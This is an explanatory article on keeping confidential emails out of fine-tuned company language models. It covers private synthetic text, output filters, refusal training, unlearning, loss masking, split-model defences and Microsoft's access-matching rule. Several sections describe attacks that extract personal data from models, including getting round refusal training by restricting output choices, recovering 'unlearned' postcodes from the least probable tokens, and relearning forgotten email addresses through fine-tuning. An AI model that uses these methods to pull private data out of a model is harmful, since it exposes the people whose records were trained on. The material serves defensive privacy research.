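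When the canaries were ordinary film reviews or news articles, the attack ranked a canary used in training above an unused one 74 per cent of the time for reviews and 68 per cent for articles (chance would give 50). An attacker who could query the generator did so 91 and 99 per cent of the time. In a further test, canaries needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the generator. Releasing only the synthetic text therefore reduces the risk considerably. The attack also used four comparison generators trained on the same data, which a real attacker would rarely have. Even with that help, it showed only that a text was in the training data, and the synthetic text almost never repeated eight consecutive words of a canary.

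These experiments also showed that the usual canaries are a poor test of synthetic text. A generator asked for a film review is unlikely to write a string of random words, so a canary made of them leaves almost no trace in the output, even though it is easy to detect in the generator itself. Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries that open like ordinary text and end in an unusual way. The opening makes the generator more likely to write something similar, and the ending is something it would have had to memorise. For film reviews, the attack's score was 76 per cent with 50-word canaries that began with 30 ordinary words, compared with 67 per cent for canaries without an ordinary opening. A company could test its own generator with an email that begins "Thanks for your message about the Leeds order" and ends with an improbable delivery instruction.

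### Tuning the generator with differential privacy

Yue and colleagues fine-tune the generator with DP-SGD to protect the real text, then sample synthetic text from the generator. They put labels before each review, such as the type of business and the number of stars, and later prompt the generator with the same labels. A manufacturer might label its emails "Department: customer service" and "Subject: late delivery". The labels must also be chosen carefully, because one such as "Project: Harrow" would itself reveal a secret.

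At epsilon 4, the generator reproduced none of the five planted secrets, even with 100 copies of each. It had still learned something about them, since their average rank among 10,000 candidates improved from 3,926 with one copy to 969 with 100. The privacy guarantee covered single reviews, so it was much weaker for a secret that appeared in 100 of them.

*SynthTextEval* (2025) reports results that look worse. Synthetic court cases contained 50.3 per cent of the distinct identifiers in the training data without differential privacy, and 48.5 per cent at epsilon 8. For healthcare records, the figures were 4.8 and 3.8 per cent. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since any collection of court cases will contain common names and dates. The percentages alone therefore don't show that the protection failed. When Amin and colleagues checked differentially private text against messages they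 had set aside, most of the matches were coincidences.

Training the working model on the generator's output uses no further privacy budget, just as prompting a privately trained model uses none. Let $G(X)$ be the synthetic emails produced from archive $X$, and $F$ the procedure that trains the working model on them. Choose any set of outcomes $O$, such as all models that complete "We will bid 42 million for" with "Harrow". Some collections of synthetic emails would lead $F$ to such a model. Call the set of those collections $S$. Then, for an archive $Y$ that lacks Pettifer's email,

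$$P(F(G(X)) \text{ is in } O) = P(G(X) \text{ is in } S) \le \delta + e^{\varepsilon} P(G(Y) \text{ is in } S) = \delta + e^{\varepsilon} P(F(G(Y)) \text{ is in } O).$$

The middle inequality is the generator's existing guarantee, so it also holds for the working model. Random choices in $F$ don't affect this as long as they don't depend on the real messages. The company can train ten models on the same synthetic emails at a total epsilon of 4, whereas training ten models directly on the archive at epsilon 4 each would bring the total to 40 under the simple rule.

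If engineers use the real emails to pick the most realistic synthetic ones, that selection needs its own share of the privacy budget. For a total epsilon of 10, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest using 9 for the generator and 1 for the selection.

### Letting the messages vote

Private Evolution avoids training a generator. Researchers first developed it for images, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text under the name Aug-PE. An untuned model writes all the text, and the private messages only influence which texts survive:

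1. The model writes a large set of candidate emails from general prompts that contain nothing private.
2. A second model turns every candidate and every real email into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. Each real email casts one vote for the closest candidate.
4. The program adds random noise to every candidate's total.
5. It keeps the candidates with the highest totals, and the model writes variations of them for the next round.

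If 600 real emails vote for a candidate about a late delivery and the noise typically shifts a total by about 10, that candidate stays near the top. Pettifer's email adds only one vote to a candidate about buying a competitor, so the noise hides it. The writing model never receives her email, so it cannot copy the password. To protect everything one person wrote, the program can scale down that person's votes so they add up to at most one.

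Voting also takes much less computing time than private training. To produce 100,000 synthetic Yelp reviews with GPT-2 Large, Xie and colleagues needed 1,764 GPU hours to tune a generator with differential privacy and another seven to sample from it. Aug-PE, the voting method, took 27 GPU hours at its fastest setting. It also works with models available only through a supplier's interface.

However, voting can only select from what the model can already write. The team tested this by generating synthetic abstracts of medical papers and training a small model on them to predict the next word. At epsilon 1, the small model's accuracy was 28.9 per cent with text from a privately tuned GPT-2 Large and 25.1 per cent with text from Aug-PE using GPT-2 Large. Aug-PE with the stronger GPT-3.5 raised it to 30.1 per cent. But GPT-3.5's first candidates, written before any voting with the private abstracts,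 gave 29.7 per cent, so nearly all of the usefulness came from what GPT-3.5 already knew.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend voting for collections of fewer than about 5,000 texts or for an epsilon below 1, and a privately tuned generator for large collections. They also describe a third approach, which *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) extended to thousands of texts. An untuned model receives private texts in many separate prompts, and a noisy combination of its predictions determines each next token. Each token can use some of the privacy budget, so 1,000 private texts yield only about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens each at epsilon 10.

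### Apple's comparison on users' devices

In 2025, Apple described a form of voting that selects synthetic emails without collecting real ones. A language model writes synthetic messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis the next morning. Apple sends their embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device computes embeddings for a sample of its user's recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them. The emails stay on the device, which sends back only a signal indicating which synthetic message it chose.

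The noise hides which message any one device chose, but Apple still learns which messages were chosen most often. If many devices choose the tennis invitation, Apple can generate a similar message about football for another round. It uses the final set to train or test features such as email summaries. Only users who have opted in to Device Analytics take part, but the people who wrote to them may not have consented.

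For a related feature that makes emoji from short prompts, Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. The email method uses the same systems to set its noise. An employer with 300 staff could not copy this threshold, because nearly all of them would have to write about a topic before it was noticed. Apple's account doesn't include epsilon, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the privacy guarantee is.

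Repeated voting is also slow when the messages are spread over many devices. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out that Aug-PE would have to send thousands of candidates to every user in each round. Their method contacts users only twice. It groups similar messages by their embeddings, computes a noisy average for each large group, and turns the averages into text.

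Differential privacy still allows a synthetic email to closely resemble one unusual real email. One proposed method addresses this by requiring synthetic text to stay away, with high probability, from any message that has too few similar messages around it. This would help an employee who wrote the only email about a rare illness, but it would do little to keep a takeover confidential if 50 emails discuss it, because those emails could be similar enough to one another that the rule doesn't apply.

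### What the synthetic messages leave out

Early tests suggested that private synthetic text was almost as useful as real text. Yue and colleagues trained one model on real Yelp reviews and another on synthetic reviews generated with differential privacy at epsilon 4. The first predicted the correct star rating 73 per cent of the time, and the second 69 per cent. They also ran a test with a million pieces of customer feedback on Microsoft products. For a property with 45 possible values, accuracy fell from 72 per cent with real feedback to 54 per cent with private synthetic feedback. Synthetic feedback without differential privacy reached only 56 per cent, so the noise added for privacy accounted for little of the loss.

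Sorting reviews requires only broad patterns, and many models can do it without further training. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested whether synthetic text passes on facts that a model does not already know. They made up a world of creatures, each with its own type, abilities and size, and described it in about 200,000 records. Each tested fact appeared in around 200 of them. A second test used news published after the model's training. Gemma 3, with four billion weights, was both the generator and the working model, so any new knowledge had to come from the records. The table gives the percentage of questions the working model answered correctly.

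| Training text | Invented creatures | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real records | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic, no guarantee | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic, epsilon 100 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, epsilon 10 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Even at epsilon 100, which guarantees almost no privacy, most of the facts disappeared. On the news questions, the model did worse after training at epsilon 10 than with no training, perhaps because the synthetic articles contained false details. Private Evolution did no better. With a smaller version of Gemma, it scored 0.2 per cent on the questions about creatures, compared with 1 per cent for the untrained model.

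The synthetic records preserved the style of the originals much better than their content. On a scale of overall similarity where 1 is a perfect match, the synthetic creature records scored 0.83 without differential privacy and 0.73 at epsilon 10. Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping is partly responsible for the loss of content, because it most weakens the signal from unpredictable names and numbers. Skipping the synthetic text and tuning the working model directly with differential privacy helped only slightly, so much of the loss occurs in private training itself.

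Private synthetic text can reproduce a fact if enough of the original messages repeat it. On the news questions, training on this text began to give better results than no training when about 600 articles supported an answer. Yue and colleagues found a similar threshold when they added differently worded reviews that praised Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant. At epsilon 4, adding 100 such reviews among 1.9 million produced no mentions in the synthetic text, and adding 1,000 produced ten. With 10,000, the subject appeared more than 32,000 times, about three times as often as in the real data.

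Few of the details a company wants its model to learn are that common. A repair procedure may appear in 30 emails, and a supplier's terms in only five. A model trained on private synthetic emails could sort complaints or write in the house style, but it would probably not know the procedure. Without the privacy guarantee, the synthetic emails would include many of the repeated facts, but they could also reveal a takeover discussed in 200 of the original emails.

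## Suppressing or deleting messages after training

Suppose the manufacturer has already tuned a model on its unscrubbed archive, and a tester finds that the model completes "The deal folder password is" with plum-tractor-88. The company can make that password useless by changing it, but it can't do the same for the price of the Harrow bid or an employee's diagnosis. To protect that information, it can block the model's answers, train the model to withhold it, try to remove it from the weights, or train a new model without the messages.

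### Filtering the output

An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind blocks any answer that contains a string from a forbidden list. It needs no training and stops exact copies of a password or card number. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who obtains the model without the filter can extract as much as before.

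A filter that catches every exact match still fails against slight paraphrasing, according to a 2022 result by Ippolito and colleagues cited in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (Kosireddy and Lucas, 2025). For example, a filter that looks for "42 million" would miss "forty-two million" and "a little over 40". Looser rules catch more variants but also block more harmless text.

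An employee can also use a filter to confirm a guess. If the filter blocks only real secrets, the employee can ask the model to repeat ten possible prices for Harrow, one at a time, and see which one is blocked.

Permissions are harder to enforce. Like a data loss prevention tool, a filter can't determine whether the "4.5 per cent" in Owen's draft salary letter comes from the confidential pay review or a public inflation report. Blocking the figure for everyone would also block it for the head of personnel, who wrote it.

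Other methods change the model's input or its token probabilities, but also leave the weights unchanged. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one that trains a second model to remember the unwanted text, then subtracts its scores from the first model's as the first model generates text. A company using this method has to keep the second model, which is trained specifically to remember the messages the company wants to suppress.

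### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training changes a model's weights to make it more likely to refuse questions about a secret. Engineers collect such questions, pair each with an answer such as "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the pairs. The model can learn to refuse without losing the fact.

Hu and colleagues tested how much personal information they could recover from a model trained to withhold it. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and tuned DeepSeek-7B until it answered every question about them correctly. They then trained it to refuse questions about some of these details. To get around the refusal, they supplied the start of the answer, such as "Angelina Miller's year of birth is", and restricted the model to characters that could come next, which for a social insurance number were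 the digits 0 to 9. The table gives the average error, where 0 per cent means they recovered every detail exactly.

| Detail | Error when asked directly | Error with restricted choices |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

A random guess at one of eight blood types would be wrong 87.5 per cent of the time, so the model seemed to have forgotten them almost completely. When its choices were restricted, it gave nine out of ten correctly. Some programming interfaces let users restrict a model's output similarly, for instance to a fixed format. An employee with only a chat window would have to find a wording that the refusal training had not covered.

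### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain messages. The most direct method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It changes the weights to make the unwanted text less probable, which raises the loss on that text. On its own this can damage the model's other abilities, so engineers usually add a second term and maximise

$$\text{average loss on messages to forget} + \lambda \cdot \text{score for preserved behaviour on messages to keep},$$

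where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the second term gets.

Training a model to make a secret less probable can expose the secret as clearly as the original memorization did. Suppose the company trains its model to unlearn the door code 730418. Training may lower the probability of 7 as the first digit so far that 7 becomes the least probable of the ten digits. If the same happens at every position, an attacker who can see all ten probabilities each time can recover the code by picking the least probable digit.

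Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent, with a term to preserve other answers, to make a model unlearn the invented postcodes. The model then answered direct questions with nonsense that contained no postcode. But by choosing the least probable letter or digit each time, the researchers recovered nearly 97 per cent of the postcode information, measured by matching characters. This test covered only five people, with four questions about each. As a check, they trained another model without the details they wanted the first model to forget. The same method revealed nothing from that model, so the recovered postcodes must have come from traces left in the unlearned one.

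Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which weakens its push against the unwanted answer as that answer becomes less probable, withstood these attacks better. But when the team searched for the most probable postcodes, their best candidate was still closer to the truth than the best of an equal number of random guesses. They also found that the settings most resistant to recovery often substantially damaged the model's general usefulness.

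These attacks require the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which most chat tools don't show. Unlearning may therefore protect a secret from ordinary colleagues but not from an engineer who can copy the weights.

### Four defences on hospital records

Szep and colleagues compared unlearning with three other defences in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They studied tasks in which names appeared in the model's input but never in the correct answer, much like sorting emails into folders. Fine-tuning a one-billion-weight Llama model to classify artificial financial documents raised the share of identifiers it could complete from 10.0 to 11.3 per cent. The increase is small, but it occurred even though the task gave the model no reason to learn names.

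The most detailed comparison used 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, from which the model had to write follow-up plans. The four defences were:

- differential privacy during fine-tuning;
- unlearning with UnDial, which lowers the model's scores for chosen names and trains it to match the lowered scores;
- regularisation, which mixes the same correction into fine-tuning;
- preference training, which rewards a version of the text with the names masked over the original.

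The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and counted correct completions. The table shows averages over several training runs.

| Training | Task score | Correct completions | Different names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 | 14.0 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27.3 | 13.0 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 | 13.8 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31.0 | 13.0 |

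The team's figure of about 40 per cent for the best reduction overstates the benefit, because one of the five ordinary runs produced 91 correct completions while the other four produced between 29 and 36. Without that run, the reduction would be about 20 per cent. The number of different names completed hardly changed, and the model could already complete 15 of them before fine-tuning. The team tried regularisation once, and the result was much worse, with 6,841 correct completions of 142 different names.

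The unlearning test was also demanding, because the researchers unlearned one set of names and tested another. It measured how far unlearning spreads to names it did not target. A company that wants to remove one known secret has an easier task.

Preference training looked much better on a larger model with eight billion weights, where it cut correct completions from 48 to 3 and lowered the task score from 0.739 to 0.701. Differential privacy and unlearning did not reduce correct completions. This was a single run, and preference training rewards the model for writing a placeholder instead of a name. Hu and colleagues' results on refusals suggest that some of the names may have remained in the weights.

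### Retraining without the messages

The cleanest way to remove a message from a trained model is to delete it from the archive and repeat the training. This is usually too expensive for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens. A company that has trained a LoRA adapter can do it much more cheaply by discarding the adapter and training a new one from the same original model. The new adapter contains nothing from the deleted message, although other copies of the confidential information may remain in the archive.

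Deleting some records can also expose others. *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (Borkar, 2023), an early study of this problem, fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles with 6,523 Enron email addresses inserted, then extracted 44 of the addresses from 2,000 samples. After deleting those 44 from the data and fine-tuning again, Borkar found 20 addresses in the output that the first model had not produced. They resembled the deleted addresses, and the retrained model assigned them higher probabilities than the first model had.

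Some of the 20 may have appeared by chance, since each set of samples contains only part of what a model has stored. But Borkar and colleagues saw the same effect in later experiments, and also found that adding more personal details to the training data put existing ones at greater risk. A company that finds 44 leaked addresses should therefore consider removing all addresses of that kind, not only the ones its test revealed.

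The old model remains a risk if anyone has kept a copy. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that an attacker who has the versions from before and after retraining can extract more of the deleted text than from the old version alone. On one data set, using both versions raised a measure of extraction success from 0.114 to 0.249 for one model and from 0.424 to 0.496 for another. Deletion therefore includes withdrawing the old adapter, including backups and copies on engineers' machines.

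### Leaving a secret out of the loss

A company that has to retrain can also change how the model learns. Loss masking keeps a sensitive passage in the training text but gives the model no credit for predicting it. Each token gets a mask $m_t$, which is 0 for protected tokens and 1 for all others, and the loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the company masks "plum-tractor-88", training no longer pushes the model to produce the password after "The deal folder password is". The password is still in the model's input when it predicts the rest of the email.

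Kosireddy and Lucas tested masking on Enron emails. They added the same invented signature, with a name, postal address, phone number and email address, to 100 messages, then fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model with and without masking. When prompted with the first lines of the signature, the model trained without masking reproduced the rest in all 100 attempts. With a blank prompt, it reproduced the signature 47 times. The masked model never reproduced it in either test. With only 100 attempts, however, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and the researchers counted only exact copies.

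A model can learn to respond to masked text even if it doesn't learn to write it. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a nonsense phrase in 100 emails and added the same notice at the end of each. They masked the phrase but not the notice. The model never produced the phrase on its own in 100 attempts, but when the researchers typed it, the model responded with the notice 89 per cent of the time. Someone who already suspects what a masked secret is might be able to confirm it by typing it and checking the model's response.

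Loss masking has the same main weakness as scrubbing, since someone has to find the secret first. If the lawyer's reply repeats the Harrow price and nobody masks it there, the model can learn it from the reply. Its advantage over scrubbing is that the sentence stays whole, so the model can learn from the surrounding text.

In Szep and colleagues' experiments, the names appeared only in the inputs, and the paper doesn't specify whether the loss covered those inputs. If it did, the model was training directly on the names, and masking the inputs from the loss might have prevented much of the memorisation.

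### Splitting the archive between two models

Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, offer a defence that doesn't require anyone to recognise the secrets. The company divides its messages into two halves and fine-tunes a separate model on each. When a user asks a question, both models and the original model calculate probabilities for the next token, and a program combines them. If a secret such as a door code appears in only one half, only the model trained on that half gives it a much higher probability, and combining the probabilities removes most of the increase.

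Taking the lower of the two models' probabilities for each digit can still reveal the door code. Suppose the first model has stored the code and gives 7 a probability of 0.91 and every other digit 0.01, while the second gives each digit 0.1. The lower values are 0.1 for 7 and 0.01 for the others. After rescaling so that they add up to 1, 7 still has a probability of 0.53, because taking the lower values keeps the first model's low probabilities for the other digits.

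The method therefore works with relative probabilities. It divides each probability by the model's typical one, the geometric mean over all tokens:

$$r(y) = \frac{p(y)}{t}, \qquad t = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i)\right)^{1/n}.$$

This gives 58 for 7 and 0.64 for every other digit in the first model, and 1 for every digit in the second. Taking the lower value for each digit and rescaling now gives 7 a probability of 0.15, not far above the 0.1 that a model without the code would assign.

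Before combining the two models, the program also discards most of what fine-tuning changed. For each model it keeps the ten most influential changes at each position and resets every other token to the original model's relative probability. The two models then differ on at most 20 of about 32,000 tokens, apart from a common rescaling, which makes a useful guarantee possible. If the second model never trained on a message, the probability of any next token $y$ satisfies

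$$\frac{p_{\text{combined}}(y)}{p_{\text{second}}(y)} \le \frac{t_{\text{combined}}}{t_{\text{second}}} \cdot e^{k},$$

where $k$ measures how far apart the two models are after this step, and $p_{\text{second}}$ and $t_{\text{second}}$ also refer to the second model after it. In the team's tests, $k$ was no more than about 0.004 for 99 per cent of prompts, so $e^k$ allows an increase of only 0.4 per cent. The other factor, the ratio of typical probabilities, has no fixed limit. Segal and colleagues expect it to be small for most prompts. The bound also applies to one token at a time, so the permitted increase multiplies over a long secret. If it were 5 per cent per digit, the chance of producing a six-digit code could rise by about a third, from one in a million to 1.3 in a million.

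The team tuned LLaMA2-7B on invented names with ten-digit identity numbers, making 50 passes through the data to encourage memorisation. An ordinary tuned model revealed 73 per cent of the numbers in full, while the combined model revealed fewer than 0.1 per cent. The protection was less complete for ordinary prose. Given the start of a mathematics abstract from the training data, the ordinary model predicted the next token correctly 84 per cent of the time and the combined model 46 per cent. For comparison, an ordinary model scored 38 per cent on abstracts it had never seen.

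The combined model predicted the next token in new text at least as well as the ordinary model. But the ordinary model had trained on only half the data, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a company would lose by using the combined model instead of a single model trained on all the data. The method also suppresses useful facts that appear in only one half, such as a repair procedure from a single email, and losing them would barely change average prediction scores.

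Quoted replies are a serious problem for this method because its guarantee assumes that at least one model never trained on the secret or an equivalent version of it. If Pettifer's email falls in one half and the lawyer's reply in the other, both models may learn the price and give it a high probability, so the lower of the two probabilities would still be high. Keeping each thread in one half would help with replies, but the Harrow bid also appears in separate threads and on Slack. Segal and colleagues suggest grouping messages with similar meanings. They cite earlier work in which related methods kept a comparable level of protection when up to a third of the data overlapped, but that work did not establish this method's guarantee for overlapping data.

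### Secrets that return after later training

Companies rarely stop training a model once it is in use. They train it on new messages, teach it new tasks or reward it for more accurate answers. A secret that the model no longer outputs in tests can reappear after such an update.

In *The Janus Interface*, an early study, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning can recover personal details that models had apparently forgotten during pretraining. They fine-tuned a model on a few real pairs of names and email addresses, then asked it for other people's addresses. With ten pairs, they recovered nearly 70 per cent of the addresses they tested from GPT-3.5-Turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $20. In GPT-2, they found that most layers still represented the link between a name and its address after the model had stopped giving the address. The main change was in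 the last layer, and a little fine-tuning largely reversed it.

That attack needed some real private data. Zhang and Mireshghallah showed that harmless training can have a similar effect. They used reinforcement learning on 1,052 questions about facts such as a person's date of birth, and rewarded the model when its answer contained the right fact. The training data contained no email addresses. They ran their test on 200 Enron addresses before and after this training.

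| Model | Addresses recalled before | After | Refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

DeepSeek's recall more than doubled although it refused no less often, so a company that tracked only refusals would have missed the change. Recall of the invented decoy addresses stayed at zero, so DeepSeek was probably not just guessing more freely. When the researchers asked it to list Enron addresses, it gave 83 real ones after training, up from 50, and the share of listed addresses that were real did not fall. They report each model at the point in training where its recall was highest, which makes the results look somewhat stronger.

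Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested a case closer to a company's own archive. They trained six small models on 3,000 pairs of names and Enron email addresses, then continued training on Wikipedia text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. To recover them, they had each model answer questions about 100 people, kept the 50 answers to which it assigned the highest probability, and trained a LoRA adapter on those answers. They supplied no real addresses at this stage and never checked whether the answers were correct. Recall rose by 6 to 21 percentage points.

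GPT-2 Medium showed the largest gain, from 42 to 63 of the 100 addresses. When the researchers attached the same adapters to a version of GPT-2 Medium that had never trained on those addresses, its score stayed at 13, so the adapters had not simply taught the model to guess better. A few of the model's guesses may have been correct by luck and so reinforced the right answers. But when the researchers used invented names instead, no guess matched any of the 100 addresses, and recall still rose by about 15 points.

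The method worked only when the addresses followed a pattern. Li and colleagues had derived each person's name from the address, which made the two easy to connect. When they paired names with random strings instead, the model recalled one of 100 strings both before and after they used the method. A random door code may therefore be harder to recover this way than an address in the company's usual format.

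Explicit unlearning also resisted the attack in this test. After moderate unlearning with NPO, recall was 71.0 per cent before the attack and 71.3 per cent afterwards. After stronger unlearning, it was 32.0 per cent both times. However, the unlearning was far from complete, since the model still gave those 32 addresses to anyone who asked. The test also covered only one method on one model.

Other experiments have restored unlearned text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless text can do this, and that having a similar sentence structure to the unlearned text matters more than sharing its topic. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger in which a model recovered unlearned business knowledge after training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. Office messages often repeat the same sentence forms, so if a company makes a model unlearn the deal-room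 code and then trains it on "The door code for the post room is 552190", the new sentence might help bring back the old code.

### Testing after each update

The result of an extraction test applies only to the version of the model that the company tested, so the company needs to repeat the test after every later round of training, even if the new data contains no confidential messages. An update that only trains the model to answer factual questions more accurately could make an old secret easier to extract.

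The tests should cover secrets the company has tried to delete, similar ones that never leaked, and made-up ones to measure how often the model guesses. For each secret, testers can compare the new version's answers and token probabilities with those of the previous version. They also need to restrict the model's choices, as Hu and colleagues did, because a refusal or a nonsensical answer can hide a fact that is still in the weights. With 500 secrets and ten ways of asking for each, a full round takes 5,000 requests, which a program can send.

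If employees can train their own adapters on top of the shared model, they could deliberately or accidentally make it reveal a secret again after the official version has passed its tests. The company needs to know about these adapters and run the same tests on them before anyone uses them. It also needs to protect the list of test questions and answers, which gathers its most sensitive facts in one file.

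## Matching access to the model with access to the messages

Filters, unlearning and differential privacy all leave a company to judge how much its model could still reveal. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose avoiding this judgement by letting people use a tuned model only if they may already read every document in its training data. If the manufacturer tunes a model on the Harrow thread, Pettifer, the lawyer and the head of personnel may use it, but Owen may not. To give Owen a model, the manufacturer has to train one without the thread.

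### Why the rule needs no estimate of memorisation

A tuned model depends on the public model it started from, the training documents and some random choices. Someone allowed to read all the documents could in principle run the same training and produce an equivalent model. Using the company's copy therefore gives that person only information they were already entitled to see.

The company trains the model only on messages that all the model's users are allowed to read, so the model would be safe to give to those users even if it had memorised every email in its training data. This holds whether the model recites an email, paraphrases it or never mentions it, and the company doesn't need to know how often an attack would succeed. The number of messages about a secret doesn't matter either, although differential privacy gives weaker protection when more messages discuss the same secret.

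The argument holds only if tuning starts from a public model. If the company starts from last year's model, which it tuned on other messages, users also need permission to read those messages.

### Choosing documents and readers together

The rule is easy to apply when a company knows who should use the model. A program checks the access control lists once and keeps each document that everyone in that group may read. If the company hasn't chosen a group, it has to weigh how many people can use the model against how much data the model can train on. A model for all staff can train only on documents that everyone may read, while a model for one person can train on everything that person may read, but nobody else can use it.

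Bhatt and colleagues describe the choice as a graph, a diagram of points connected by lines. Each point stands for a document or a person (or a group, such as a mailing list), and a line joins each document to each person who may read it. A choice of documents and people is safe if every chosen document has a line to every chosen person. Mathematicians call this arrangement a biclique.

Suppose an archive holds five documents. A is Pettifer, B the lawyer, C the head of personnel and D Owen.

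| Document | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| 1. Holiday dates for all staff | A, B, C, D |
| 2. Pettifer's email about Harrow | A, B, C |
| 3. The lawyer's reply | A, B, C |
| 4. Advice on a lawsuit | A, B |
| 5. Pettifer's notes for the board | A |

One way to score a choice is to multiply the number of people by the number of documents, which gives the number of lines in the biclique.

| People served | Documents allowed | Score |
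|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 3 | 9 |
| A, B | 4 | 8 |
| A | 5 | 5 |

The best choice serves A, B and C with the first three documents. The score is crude because a one-line reply counts as much as a long report, and a mailing list counts as one reader no matter how many people are on it. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important users or documents.

Four people can form 15 groups, but 300 employees can form about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. A good program doesn't have to check them all, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Existing search methods need much more computation when the graph has many lines, as company graphs often do.

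The paper therefore uses a shortcut. Its program takes each distinct access list as a candidate group, finds every document that the whole group may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It discards candidates with too few people or documents and keeps the one with the highest score. The example has four distinct lists, which match the four groups in the table, so the program finds the score of 9.

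The shortcut always finds the best group of readers if that group matches some document's access list, but it can miss the group otherwise. Suppose Pettifer and the lawyer exchange 20 emails, copying the head of personnel on ten and the chief engineer on the other ten. A model for just Pettifer and the lawyer would score 2 × 20 = 40. But no email has only those two on its list, so the program checks only the two groups of three, which score 3 × 10 = 30 each. Bhatt and colleagues expect the shortcut to work well where a few access lists cover many files.

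### The rule in Copilot Tuning

Microsoft built an initial version of this method into Copilot Tuning. In an early description, Microsoft said the product left a file out of the training data if the security groups chosen for the model could not open it.

According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, Copilot Tuning trains only on content that a user selects from SharePoint, the company's document store, and not on mailboxes. During the preview, only organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences qualified. The product copies the selected files into a snapshot and records who could read them at that time. Later edits to the files don't change the snapshot, and the organisation's rules for deleting old files and preventing data loss don't apply to it.

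Deleting a tuned agent also deletes its model and snapshot. Microsoft advises that an organisation has to retrain a model if someone whose data went into it makes a valid deletion request under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

In August 2026, Microsoft paused new tuning through Copilot Tuning's existing templates. According to *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, a repost of the notice by the IT company itelio, Microsoft would discard any runs not finished by 20 August. Agents that already use tuned models continue to work. Microsoft scheduled the replacement, in its agent-building tool Copilot Studio, for preview in September and general release from December.

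Microsoft's related service, Frontier Tuning, trains models by reinforcement learning on a company's own workflows. In *Frontier Tuning* (2026), Bhatt's co-author Ranveer Chandra announced a private preview in June and said that Copilot Studio would also offer the service. Chandra promises the same rule, that only people who could see the data behind a model will have access to it.

### Wrong permissions and changing ones

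The rule protects a document only as well as its access list does. Suppose Pettifer saves her board notes in a folder that all four people can open. The best choice is still a model that serves A, B and C, but it now trains on four documents and scores 12. The lawyer and the head of personnel could then get the notes from the model. They could also have opened the file, but they would have had to find it first, whereas the model might put its contents in a draft. The scoring makes this kind of mistake more harmful, because a file open to too many people can be used to train the models with the most users.

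Retrieval also inherits any errors in the permissions. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report about Microsoft Copilot customers who found that it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. Correcting the permissions is enough to fix retrieval, but a company with a tuned model also has to withdraw or retrain it. Bhatt and colleagues leave wrong and changing permissions to future work.

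Correct permissions also change. If the head of personnel loses access to the lawyer's reply after training, the company has to block that person from the model or train a new one without the reply. A single change is enough to break the rule, so a large training set will break it often. If each of 10,000 documents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a permitted reader in a given month, the chance that at least one did would be

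$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

A company could compare the lists every night and block the affected users, but some of them might then have no model to use until the next round of training. According to Microsoft's early description of Copilot Tuning, administrators had to update a model's permissions themselves when the permissions on the training files changed.

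Access is easiest to end when an employee leaves the company, because closing the account cuts off both the mail and the model, unless the employee kept a copy of the adapter. An employee who moves from finance to sales keeps the account, so an administrator has to remember to remove access to the finance team's model as well as its folders. A new finance manager can't use the team's model until the company lets the manager read every document it was trained on, including old ones unrelated to the job.

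### Why email fits the rule badly

The rule suits shared folders much better than ordinary email. If ten people in customer service may all read the team's mailbox or Slack channel, one model for the team can train on all of it. Most emails are open only to the sender and a few recipients. All 300 employees may have received the holiday notice, but such announcements teach a model little about how people do their jobs. Pettifer and the lawyer share more useful messages, but a company would struggle to justify a model for two people, and a few hundred emails may not be enough to train a good one.

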